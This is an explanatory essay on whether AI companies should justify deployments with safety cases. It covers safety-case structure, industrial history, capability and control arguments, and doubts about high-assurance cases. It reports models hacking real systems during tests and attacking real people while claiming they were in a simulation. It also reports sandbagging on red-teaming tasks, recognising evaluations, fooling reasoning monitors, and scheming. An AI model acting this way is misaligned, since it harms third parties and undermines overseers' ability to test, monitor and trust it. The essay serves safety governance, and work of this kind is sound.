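# The norm that AI companies should justify deployments with safety cases

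## What a safety case is and what the norm asks of AI companies

A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system argue, step by step and from evidence, that it is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have had to write them for decades. Since 2024, researchers, including some at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), have argued that AI companies should also write them for their frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable in existence. A company would usually write one when deciding whether to deploy a model, either to the public or internally.

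In a safety case, a company explains in writing how its test results support the conclusion that a model is safe, so that a reader can follow each step and dispute any of them. Suppose a company announces that a new model is safe because it answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly on a test of its ability to help make a biological weapon. An outsider cannot judge that conclusion without knowing what score would have worried the company, whether the testers gave the model the tools and repeated attempts that a determined user would give it, and whether exam questions predict anything about work in a laboratory. The company would have to address these points in its safety case.

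### The four components

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objectives define what counts as "safe enough". An objective can be a numerical limit, for example that the chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. It can also be a comparison, for example that a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a human driver. Early safety cases for AI would probably use rougher objectives, such as a list of abilities that the model must not have.

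The arguments break the objective into smaller claims and connect each claim to evidence. A reviewer can then check separately whether the smaller claims, if all true, would establish the objective, and whether the evidence supports each of them. Evidence can be almost anything observable, such as test results, reports from people hired to attack the model's safeguards, expert surveys, forecasts, and records of how the company runs itself.

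The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the model, which safeguards are running and what changes would void the case. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model through the developer's servers, while an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer allows a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and must write a new case once users have used up that margin. Scope is hard to define for frontier models because people use them for so many things that nobody can examine every possible use. A developer might have to argue for particular applications instead of general release.

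These components separate a safety case from three documents that resemble it. Readers of a test report must work out for themselves what the scores imply. A checklist of good practice shows that the developer took certain steps, but a developer can take them all and still release a dangerous model. A safety framework is a company-wide policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when they appear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve that AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A framework covers every frontier model the company builds, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. A developer can use its framework in a safety case by arguing that the new model stays below every threshold in it. But as Buhl and colleagues point out, the developer must then also defend the thresholds by explaining why a model just below them is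 safe enough to release.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most AI proposals tie the safety case to the moment of release. In their field, safety engineering, engineers start the case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and a run of test flights without a crash would not be enough to show that it is safe. They think AI safety cases too often rest only on the developer having found nothing wrong at the end. Buhl and colleagues do recommend drafting the case during development and revising it after release, though deployment is their main example. Timing matters because a company that starts its case after training has missed the chance for remedies such as training the model differently to make it less useful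 for making weapons.

### Where safety cases come from

Britain began requiring safety cases in response to major accidents. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries and traced the earliest requirement to the fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957. Parliament responded with the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences and required a safety case. The oil industry followed after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, note that the first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was for every operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Railways followed in 1994, after a fatal fire at King's Cross and a derailment at Clapham, while privatisation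 was splitting the network among many companies.

The accidents discredited an older way of regulating, in which the state wrote detailed technical rules and the operator showed that it complied. An operator can follow every rule and still run a plant with a hazard that the rule-writers never thought of. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) reports that the inquiries found compliance with standards and a good past record were not enough on their own. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how it meets that goal. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining “Safety Case”*, written for American regulators, stresses that operators must still specify the technical standards they will follow, and that the regulator can then enforce them.

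This appeals to people who work on AI, probably because nobody knows with much confidence which specific precautions make a frontier model safe. Buhl and colleagues argue that rules written now could lock in practices that turn out to be inadequate or pointless.

### Three strengths of the norm

"AI companies should make safety cases" can mean demands of very different weight.

The mildest demand is that the company publish how it interprets its test results, why they support the decision to deploy, and what results would have changed its mind. No outsider needs any power over the decision. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation certification, recommends a strict form of this for governance documents: their authors should state at the time of writing what evidence will demonstrate compliance, what makes that evidence sufficient, and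 how they will deal with deviations. The timing matters because a company that chooses its criteria after seeing the scores can usually find some that the model meets.

The norm demands more of companies when it requires outside review. Before each deployment, the company submits a written safety case to people who do not work for it, and they can question it. Buhl and colleagues describe a light regulatory form, in which developers must file safety cases when they deploy frontier models, but the regulator cannot penalise or restrict developers. The regulator would gain information and practice in reading safety cases before anyone decided whether it needed enforcement powers.

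In its strictest form, the norm bars deployment unless there is a convincing argument that risk is below a stated threshold. Offshore oil regulation in Britain and Australia works roughly this way. Hopkins describes how an operator submits its argument to the regulator and gets its licence if the regulator accepts it. For AI, the most demanding version would require a high-assurance safety case, which auditors can check and which shows that catastrophic risk is very low, not just that nobody found any. It is unclear who would set the threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to get developers to apply comparable standards of acceptable risk as an unresolved problem, and finds guidance on using risk analysis in safety cases underdeveloped. If each company sets its own threshold, the requirement may not block many deployments.

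Few of the norm's advocates ask companies to withhold every frontier model until it has a safety case. In its 2024 research plans, AISI suggested that developers build safety cases suited to their own systems, and called them an important part of a developer's approach, though not the only one. It thought that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of that time, and proposed to write sketches in the meantime.

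Buhl and colleagues go further and want developers to start producing and sharing safety cases now, and to commit to using them in future deployment decisions. They warn decision-makers not to rely on these early cases until the methods are more reliable. But they think developers should hold back a sufficiently advanced system until someone can produce an adequate case for it, even if the science needed to make that case isn't ready yet.

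In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman announced a website that listed actions frontier AI companies should take for safety and scored several companies against the list. He ran it alone, with no funding or affiliation. In the comments on the post, he said that he had first hoped for public attention, had realised he was not on track to get it, and had launched largely for feedback on whether to continue.

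In June 2024, in *Companies’ safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI*, Stein-Perlman defined a safety case for deployment in much the usual sense, as an argument that a given model can be deployed safely under given arrangements. He credited the idea to a paper by Joshua Clymer and co-authors, which also classifies the arguments a developer might use. He found much the same unstated safety case in the published plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and in the commitments that sixteen companies made at Seoul. The company will test for dangerous capabilities before it releases a model to the public, and if it finds them above a set level, it will add protections before release. He considered this a solid case for the models of that time if the company could prove that they lacked dangerous capabilities. He thought later models would need an argument that deployment was safe despite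 such capabilities. He also criticized the plans for taking little account of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them. Such a model might escape while the company was using it internally.

His October 2024 post, *What AI companies should do*, comes closer to stating the norm, though with many hedges. It asks responsible companies to plan ahead. By the time AI can triple the pace of research and development, a company should be doing "something like" the following: assess the risks well, present the results and its deployment plans to external auditors, answer their requests for more information, and have them publish summaries with an overall estimate of the risk. The company would "perhaps" make risk cases and safety cases for each planned deployment. He does not give the auditors a veto. In a footnote, he lists this scheme as one of two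 recommendations whose cost-effectiveness he was unsure of, since the benefit may be small if one company acts alone.

The "risk case" he mentions is the opposing argument that the system is dangerous. His wording has the company prepare both cases, while other proposals have people outside the company write the risk case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

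### The argument for the norm

Four premises support the norm, and the heavier demands need more of them.

Few people dispute that test results need interpretation. AISI gives the example of a red team, a group that tries to break a system's safeguards. If the red team fails, the safeguards may be strong, or the team may have been weak or had little reason to try, and the company needs a further argument to tell which. Similarly, a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers did too little to bring out its full ability (poor elicitation). The need for interpretation is nearly enough to justify the demand for an explanation. A company that deploys a model on the strength of its test scores already relies on some interpretation of them, and the demand is that it write that interpretation down.

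The developer also holds most of the relevant information. Buhl and colleagues observe that AI companies employ much of the expertise, learn about their models earliest and have practical knowledge that reporting rules might not capture, so it is efficient to make them show that their models are safe. This is broadly right, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that other businesses build products on these models, and that safety depends on the whole system, including the people in it. For instance, Google DeepMind's argument that its model could not do severe harm by scheming covered deployment inside Google and DeepMind, so it is of limited help to a customer elsewhere. The 2026 paper recommends that developers supply cases their customers can build on, stating the conditions under which each claim holds and what the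 customer must do to keep it true.

The developer knows the most about its system, but that does not make it a good judge of its own safety case, because it stands to gain from a favourable answer. Hopkins reports that safety-case regimes have worked well only under a competent, independent and well-resourced regulator. These points support having the developer write the case and somebody else assess it.

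The idea that writing out the reasoning exposes its gaps is more contentious. Buhl and colleagues expect it to help people notice flaws, see what follows when a safeguard stops working, and locate exactly where they disagree. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, describes the opposite experience in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He found that safety cases tended to become self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them argued that the equipment was safe when they should have been looking for ways in which it might not be. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a related worry about how the exercise affects a company's thinking and would rather see developers concentrate on collecting evidence. There is little data to settle the matter; Sujan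 and colleagues found that industries adopted safety cases because the idea looked sensible. How much one-sidedness matters depends on the document's purpose, since a one-sided case can still give outside reviewers something definite to challenge.

The last premise is that a system counts as unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues include this presumption in their definition of a safety case, but in practice only the gate depends on it. Adopting it would reverse current practice in AI. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* contrasts aviation, where the operator must prove that a system is still valid, with AI, where people assume that a deployment is valid until something goes wrong.

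Whether to presume AI systems dangerous until they are shown to be safe depends mostly on how large the risk is, and experts disagree about that. Among the conditions that favour safety cases over fixed rules, Buhl and colleagues judged it "likely" that developers know more than regulators but only "possible" that frontier AI poses high risk. AISI records strong disagreement among researchers about both the likelihood of severe harm and whether particular safety methods work. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very improbable will think the presumption delays useful products for little benefit. Yet the threshold can be so strict that even a sceptic's estimate exceeds it. If a developer estimates a one-in-a-million yearly chance that a model will cause a thousand-death event, that estimate is still ten times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example, and the developer would have to withhold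 the model or defend a looser limit. One compromise, close to Buhl and colleagues' own position, is to presume danger only for the most capable systems and require less for the rest.

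## How a developer would argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail how a developer could argue that a frontier model is safe. It and a paper by Buhl and colleagues have become the field's two standard references. Feakins and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report draws on both to define safety cases, and that AISI based its own examples on the arguments in *Safety Cases*.

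### Six steps for one model

Suppose a company wants to offer a new model to anyone who opens an account on its website. A second AI model, the monitor, will check the new model's outputs, and employees will review whatever it flags.

The company begins by describing what it wants to deploy and to whom. The description has to cover everything the service needs to run safely, including the model, the watchdog, the reviewers and the company's procedures. The company also sets a deployment window, and somebody must reassess the case when it ends.

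In the second step, the company lists the specific outcomes it has to rule out, because the claim "This will not cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test. One such outcome is that somebody uses the model to develop a weapon of mass destruction. Another is that the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leave the company's servers. Outsiders could steal the weights, or the model could copy itself out, and each possibility needs its own argument.

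Third, the company justifies its assumptions about the setting, which concern people and equipment rather than the model's behaviour. For example, it may assume that its security will keep thieves out, and it could test this by hiring outside auditors to try to break in.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an account that shows what can happen when an assumption of this kind is false. In a set of cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, the prompts told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet, and in four incidents they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. The earliest was in January, but a first search missed it and the company did not find it until August or later. Although these were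 tests rather than a public release, a safety case for running them would have had to state that there was no internet connection, and a reviewer could have asked how anyone had checked.

In the fourth step, the company splits the system into parts. A popular service may run millions of copies of a model, too many to analyse together, so the company might treat one copy and its watchdog as a unit.

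It then estimates the chance that at least one unit causes a listed outcome on its own. If there are *n* independent units and each has a probability *p* of doing so, the overall risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a million units and a one-in-a-billion chance for each, that comes to about 0.1 per cent. Clymer and colleagues think this formula is too crude, partly because a company that catches a failed attempt will react. Suppose it shuts down every copy the first time it catches one attempting something catastrophic. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the company catches one. If attempts are independent, the chance of that is

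P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

If 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, 49 are caught and the other 50 fail unnoticed, the model has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding before it is caught. The company multiplies this by the probability that the model makes a competent attempt at all. The model may learn how the defences work from attempts that fail unnoticed, so Clymer and colleagues suggest giving it some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

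The last step is to assess what the units might do together. Thousands of copies could launch cyberattacks at once, leaving the company no time to learn from the first one. They could also pool their knowledge to do weapons research that no single copy could manage. The company could measure how the quality of such research changes as the number of copies grows from ten to a hundred to a thousand, and it could monitor messages between copies for signs of coordination. This is harder than assessing one unit, and Clymer and colleagues accept that standard capability tests may become impractical at that scale.

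### Four kinds of argument

In the last two steps, the company must argue that bad outcomes are unlikely. Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for this into four kinds, which they illustrate with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

An inability argument is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, just as an infant could not steal a diamond. A control argument is that the model might be able to cause one if left alone but cannot get past the developer's restrictions, like a robber in jail. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, like a person who does not steal. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that the system is safe, as the diamond's owner might rely on the head of a security firm. The developer must first show that the advisers are at least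 as competent as the human decision-makers and that they give their honest judgement.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in order as models became more powerful. A single safety case can also combine them, for instance by arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause harm with biological weapons and that control measures would prevent harm from hacking.

### The premises of an inability argument

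An inability argument has six premises:

1. A red team has identified ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause the unacceptable outcomes if nothing restricted the model.
2. The team has designed safe substitutes, called proxy tasks, such that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans either.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which means further training aimed at those tasks.
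4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment window, even if it learns from use or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous plans, compared with the users and the model.

A test result shows only that the model failed the tasks. The developer has to argue for every other step towards the conclusion that the model is safe, and three of those steps are especially weak.

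The argument depends partly on the choice of proxy tasks. Testers can't safely ask a model to make a biological weapon, so they might ask it questions about the subject instead. To rule out that a model could acquire money and power by itself, they might check whether it can open an account on an online marketplace for small jobs. Testers must then judge whether a model that fails these tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones.

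Eliciting a model's full abilities is also difficult. The usual method is to train the model to imitate human demonstrations of a task. This can fail because there are too few demonstrations, because the training goes wrong, or because the model could do the task in a way that the demonstrators never used. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. Clymer and colleagues say that the assumptions behind the method are not well understood. Tests can also understate a model's abilities if their budget is too small. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks in April 2026, it limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, so its failures there are weak evidence of what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

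The red team will also miss some strategies. Users keep inventing better prompts and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), which can make a model more capable after its release. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which the developer can demonstrate by showing that the model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task. The developer could instead watch for improvements in scaffolding and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, but only if the weights are still secure, because the developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

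An inability argument can be very strong when the model falls far short of the dangerous abilities. It is also the first kind of argument to stop working as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues expect that a model able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would also have some of those abilities.

### AISI's template for hacking

When AISI announced its work on safety cases in 2024, it thought capability tests were enough for the models of the time, because those models could not cause harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. It started joint projects with two frontier AI companies and several research groups to sketch safety cases for more advanced models. It wanted each sketch to be detailed, even where the details were guesses, because flaws are easier to find in a specific argument than in a general one.

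*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) came out of this work and was written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It gives developers a template for arguing that a model cannot add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. The template starts with that claim and breaks it down until tests can support each part.

The developer first separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. Nobody can test for attacks that haven't been imagined, so for new kinds the developer promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when the threat changes, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues note that this could fail because the harm might come faster than the response, or because a company has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its product.

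For familiar attacks, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, starting with those that demand the least skill. In the main example, a person with no technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model does not make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up. The developer tests this with proxy tasks, which are capture-the-flag exercises where the player must find text hidden in a computer system. To decide what score should cause concern, the testers need to know how real novices and apprentices score on the same exercises with only an internet search to help them. However, volunteers in an experiment may try less hard than criminals, and a company under commercial pressure may pick exercises that its model fails.

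The template also requires the developer to argue that the testers did not underestimate the model, whether because they made too little effort or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that by November 2026 OpenAI had found the model quietly holding back on some internal tasks.

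A company can use a case like this to apply its safety framework to a particular model. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, published on AISI's website, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe how a developer might write one to check that a forthcoming system meets the framework's commitments, then send it to outsiders who try to find faults in it. After release, if somebody posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) on social media, staff can check whether the safety case already allowed for it and whether the existing safeguards are enough. Buhl and colleagues add that basic questions, such as how to word the top claim, remain open.

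### Where inability has run out

OpenAI's safety framework has two relevant levels of hacking ability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical for its forthcoming model, Astra.

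Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls, and AISI had not planted any route into it. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, and AISI interprets the new results as a rapid advance in hacking ability since then. The results also bear on the Critical threshold, because the models broke into a well-defended network without human help, though only a simulated one.

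Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a network. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The paper also stresses that the safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

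An inability argument, however, has to hold for a model without safeguards, so it was right to switch them off for the test. The head start and the lack of defenders are better reasons for doubt. A developer could argue that an alert security team would have stopped the attack, but it would then be relying on the defences of every company an attacker might choose, and would have little margin of safety left. Irregular and AISI used different targets, so their findings do not strictly conflict. But a developer that had claimed in September that GPT-6 Astra could not breach hardened networks would have had to reopen its safety case within three months.

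The argument from inability therefore no longer works for these two models when the danger is hacking, though it may still work for weaker models or other dangers. A safety case for GPT-6 Astra has to rest on restrictions and on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI points to evidence of both kinds. It monitors all of the model's work, including its written reasoning, and requires the model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. It also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

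### Rare failures and changed conditions

To argue that a capable model is trustworthy, a developer has to show that it behaved well in a wide range of reliable tests and that it will keep behaving well after release. Clymer and colleagues see two main obstacles to showing the second.

The first obstacle is that some failures are too rare to appear in testing. If a model fails badly on one prompt in ten million, a test with a million prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, but the failure would occur about ten times a day in a service that handles a hundred million prompts daily. Clymer and colleagues doubt that anyone can show that every copy of a model will always behave well. They propose designing the system so that several components must fail at once before anything terrible happens, just as a car with independent brakes on each wheel can still stop if one cable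 snaps.

That works only if the components fail independently. A model and its monitor may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, or one jailbreak may defeat both. Anthropic found a failure of this sort when it checked whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins it described in September. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the setting was a simulation. A new monitor that reads this reasoning treated this as true and would have missed the attack, although Anthropic's live blocking monitors catch such behaviour reliably.

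The other obstacle is that conditions change between testing and use. The public will put far more effort into jailbreaks than any test team, and a model may run longer or receive harder tasks than in testing. A developer can release the model in stages and watch whether isolated failures become more common. Staged release protects less against many copies failing together, which can happen without earlier warning signs. The worst case is a scheming model that behaves well until it has a real chance of success. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out for advanced systems would probably take fundamental research advances.

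Anthropic's experience suggests that ordinary gaps in testing are already a serious problem. Its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added tests for that situation, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

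### Adding up the risks

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers can, if they wish, give each claim in the safety case a probability and combine them into one estimate of risk. The chance that two claims both hold is

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. The chance that at least one of two bad outcomes occurs is

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)].

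Adding the probabilities of the bad outcomes gives an upper bound on the chance that at least one of them happens. The company then compares this total with an acceptable level of risk. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1 per cent per deployment window as an example, and want lower levels for worse catastrophes.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the company has three threat models and puts their risks at 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 per cent. The total is at most 0.09 per cent, so the model passes. But those figures assume that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that it is not, perhaps because the red team missed something important, and that the risk in that case is 1 per cent. The total becomes

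0.95 × 0.09% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.136%,

and the model fails. To pass, the company would have to get the chance of a faulty argument down to about 1.1 per cent.

Buhl and colleagues give an example limit of one in ten million a year, only to show what a safety case might look like. If the deployment window is a year, that limit is ten thousand times stricter. Even if the three threat models carried no risk, the company could then accept no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance that its argument was faulty. Anyone would probably struggle to justify that much confidence in an argument with premises like those above.

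Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits. They think tying test scores to a number would suggest more precision than anyone can yet deliver, though they concede that a limit in words leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In the illustration, the model failed because of the 5 per cent and 1 per cent figures, and a developer could not get either from a capability test.

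## Whether sound safety cases can be made and trusted

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that companies can make high-assurance safety cases for the systems that would most need them. In January 2025 he estimated that companies would have less than a 20 per cent chance of making such cases for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all work done on a computer, if they built it within four years.

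### Getting below 0.25 per cent

Greenblatt's limit is a 0.25 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the whole life of the company. Each safety case could account for only part of that risk. He guesses that this limit would be roughly acceptable by ordinary moral standards if the company faced no pressure from rivals to hurry, and he has some sympathy for a limit of 1 per cent. He does not set it at zero because delay also leads to deaths. About 0.7 per cent of the population dies each year, and advanced AI might prevent some of those deaths.

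To stay within the limit, a company would have to protect the model's weights from thieves, who could run the model without its safeguards. Greenblatt thinks this requires the highest of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level can withstand even the top-priority hacking operations of the most capable states. He expected no company to reach it within four years, particularly without severely reducing its researchers' productivity.

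The company would also have to deal with scheming, which good behaviour in tests does little to rule out. Suppose that the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all look reassuring. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 15 per cent chance of this, and that he might then put the probability of scheming at 3 per cent. To get from there to 0.25 per cent, the company needs further evidence that improves the odds by a factor of

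(0.03 / 0.97) ÷ (0.0025 / 0.9975) ≈ 12.3.

Greenblatt gives the figure as 13 to 1. The extra evidence might come from a control argument. But he thinks there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that no practical restrictions would reduce the risk tenfold, and a tenfold reduction would still leave the risk at 0.3 per cent. The calculation also allocates the entire risk budget to scheming, leaving none for theft or for insiders who use the model to seize power.

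The result depends heavily on how likely scheming seemed at first. Greenblatt believes other respected researchers are at most two to four times more optimistic than he is. Someone four times more optimistic would end up at nearly 0.8 per cent after the same reassuring evidence, which is still three times the limit.

Earlier AI systems could do some of the missing research. Greenblatt estimates that they might add the equivalent of six years' work before the system that outperforms experts arrives. About five of those years would come from systems that speed up research tenfold, and the company would first need a safety case showing that these systems were not sabotaging the work.

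Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, is more hopeful. He thinks companies can already give high assurance that criminals will not misuse their models, for example by showing that jailbreaks are very hard to find. He does not expect high assurance for vastly superhuman AI for at least five years, but he thinks developers could become more than 90 per cent confident, or even 95 per cent if they had a couple of years for careful research. They would start with a system they trust on a limited range of tasks, have it build and vouch for a more capable one, and then repeat the process. He acknowledges that many people would disagree with him. Even 95 per cent confidence leaves a 5 per cent risk, which is twenty times Greenblatt's limit, so neither man thinks companies could meet that limit soon.

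### Why companies would not wait

A company that could not make a high-assurance case might have to pause for many years. Greenblatt expects no frontier company to pause alone, because one that did would stop being a frontier company. In most circumstances he would not want even the more responsible companies to pause, since they could use their own powerful systems to reduce the risk from other companies' systems. The leaders of less responsible companies will probably reason the same way about themselves. Greenblatt thinks companies would probably carry on even if they believed they were causing a 5 per cent risk of existential catastrophe every year, though some might stop if their leaders put the risk above 50 per cent.

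For this reason he prefers plain risk analysis to safety cases. Some tests are useful only if the result is good enough to go into the safety case, because a bad result would not change anybody's plans. He would rather researchers look for evidence of danger that outsiders can understand, or work out which safety techniques work best. He accepts that someone much more optimistic about regulation might disagree.

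A defender of strictly requiring safety cases can reply that if nobody can show a system to be safe, nobody should deploy it. An airline can't fly an uncertified aircraft just because certification would take too long. But the aviation rule works because it binds every airline, and Greenblatt thought governments were unlikely to act strongly enough, or companies to coordinate, in the time available.

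His argument therefore counts against expecting companies to impose a gate on themselves, at least for the most capable systems. It does little to weaken the milder forms of the norm, in which a company explains its reasoning or lets outsiders question it. A company that cannot get its estimate below 3 per cent can still publish the estimate and its reasons, and that document would be more useful to the public than one about a harmless model.

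### Models that recognise tests

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Greenblatt's view that scheming is hard to rule out. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI research.

A model can consider that possibility without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic that is more informative about behaviour. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic examined transcripts of its automated audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model's awareness of being in a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little or nothing about how much this awareness changes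 the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, or it may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that the setting is a simulation.

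If testers follow that advice, bad behaviour in a test still counts fully as evidence, but good behaviour counts for less as models get better at spotting tests. This weakens a safety case more than an ordinary risk analysis, because a safety case needs evidence of good behaviour.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a company can argue in these conditions. One of the eight claims in its argument about misalignment is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four smaller claims support this one: one draws on experience with earlier models, two concern training, and one rests on the company's assessment of the current models. From each, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could make a strong case if they were independent, but they may not be,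 because models that recognise tests could distort both the current assessment and the good record of earlier models. Anthropic lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes as a limitation of its argument.

Control arguments have a related problem, because monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning is informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

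### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. If they could explain a model completely, a developer could argue that it was not scheming, and would not have to rely on its behaviour as evidence. Greenblatt thought a complete explanation very unlikely within four years, though not impossible.

Two leading interpretability teams have stopped making a full understanding of neural networks' mechanisms their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved over the past year towards work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In December 2025, Smith described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Developers should probably not count on having a complete explanation of a frontier model for a safety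 case any time soon.

Despite its drawbacks, the change should give developers more evidence that they can use in safety cases now. Lindsey explains that Anthropic needs these tools to investigate misbehaviour and to catch problems that no longer appear in models' writing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The 43 per cent figure illustrates what the tools can contribute, because someone reading only the transcripts would have missed any awareness that the model did not put into words.

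Still, finding some hidden thoughts does not show that there are no others. To know how often a tool misses scheming, researchers would have to test it on models that really scheme, and Greenblatt expects realistic substitutes to be hard to build. For now, interpretability seems better suited to finding problems in a model than to ruling them out.

### Authors who argue for the answer they want

Even with good evidence, a developer may write a poor safety case because it wants to release the product. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Haddon-Cave's inquiry reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case, completed not long before the fire, had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had been flying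 for about thirty years. An independent adviser who was supposed to check their work did not do so properly.

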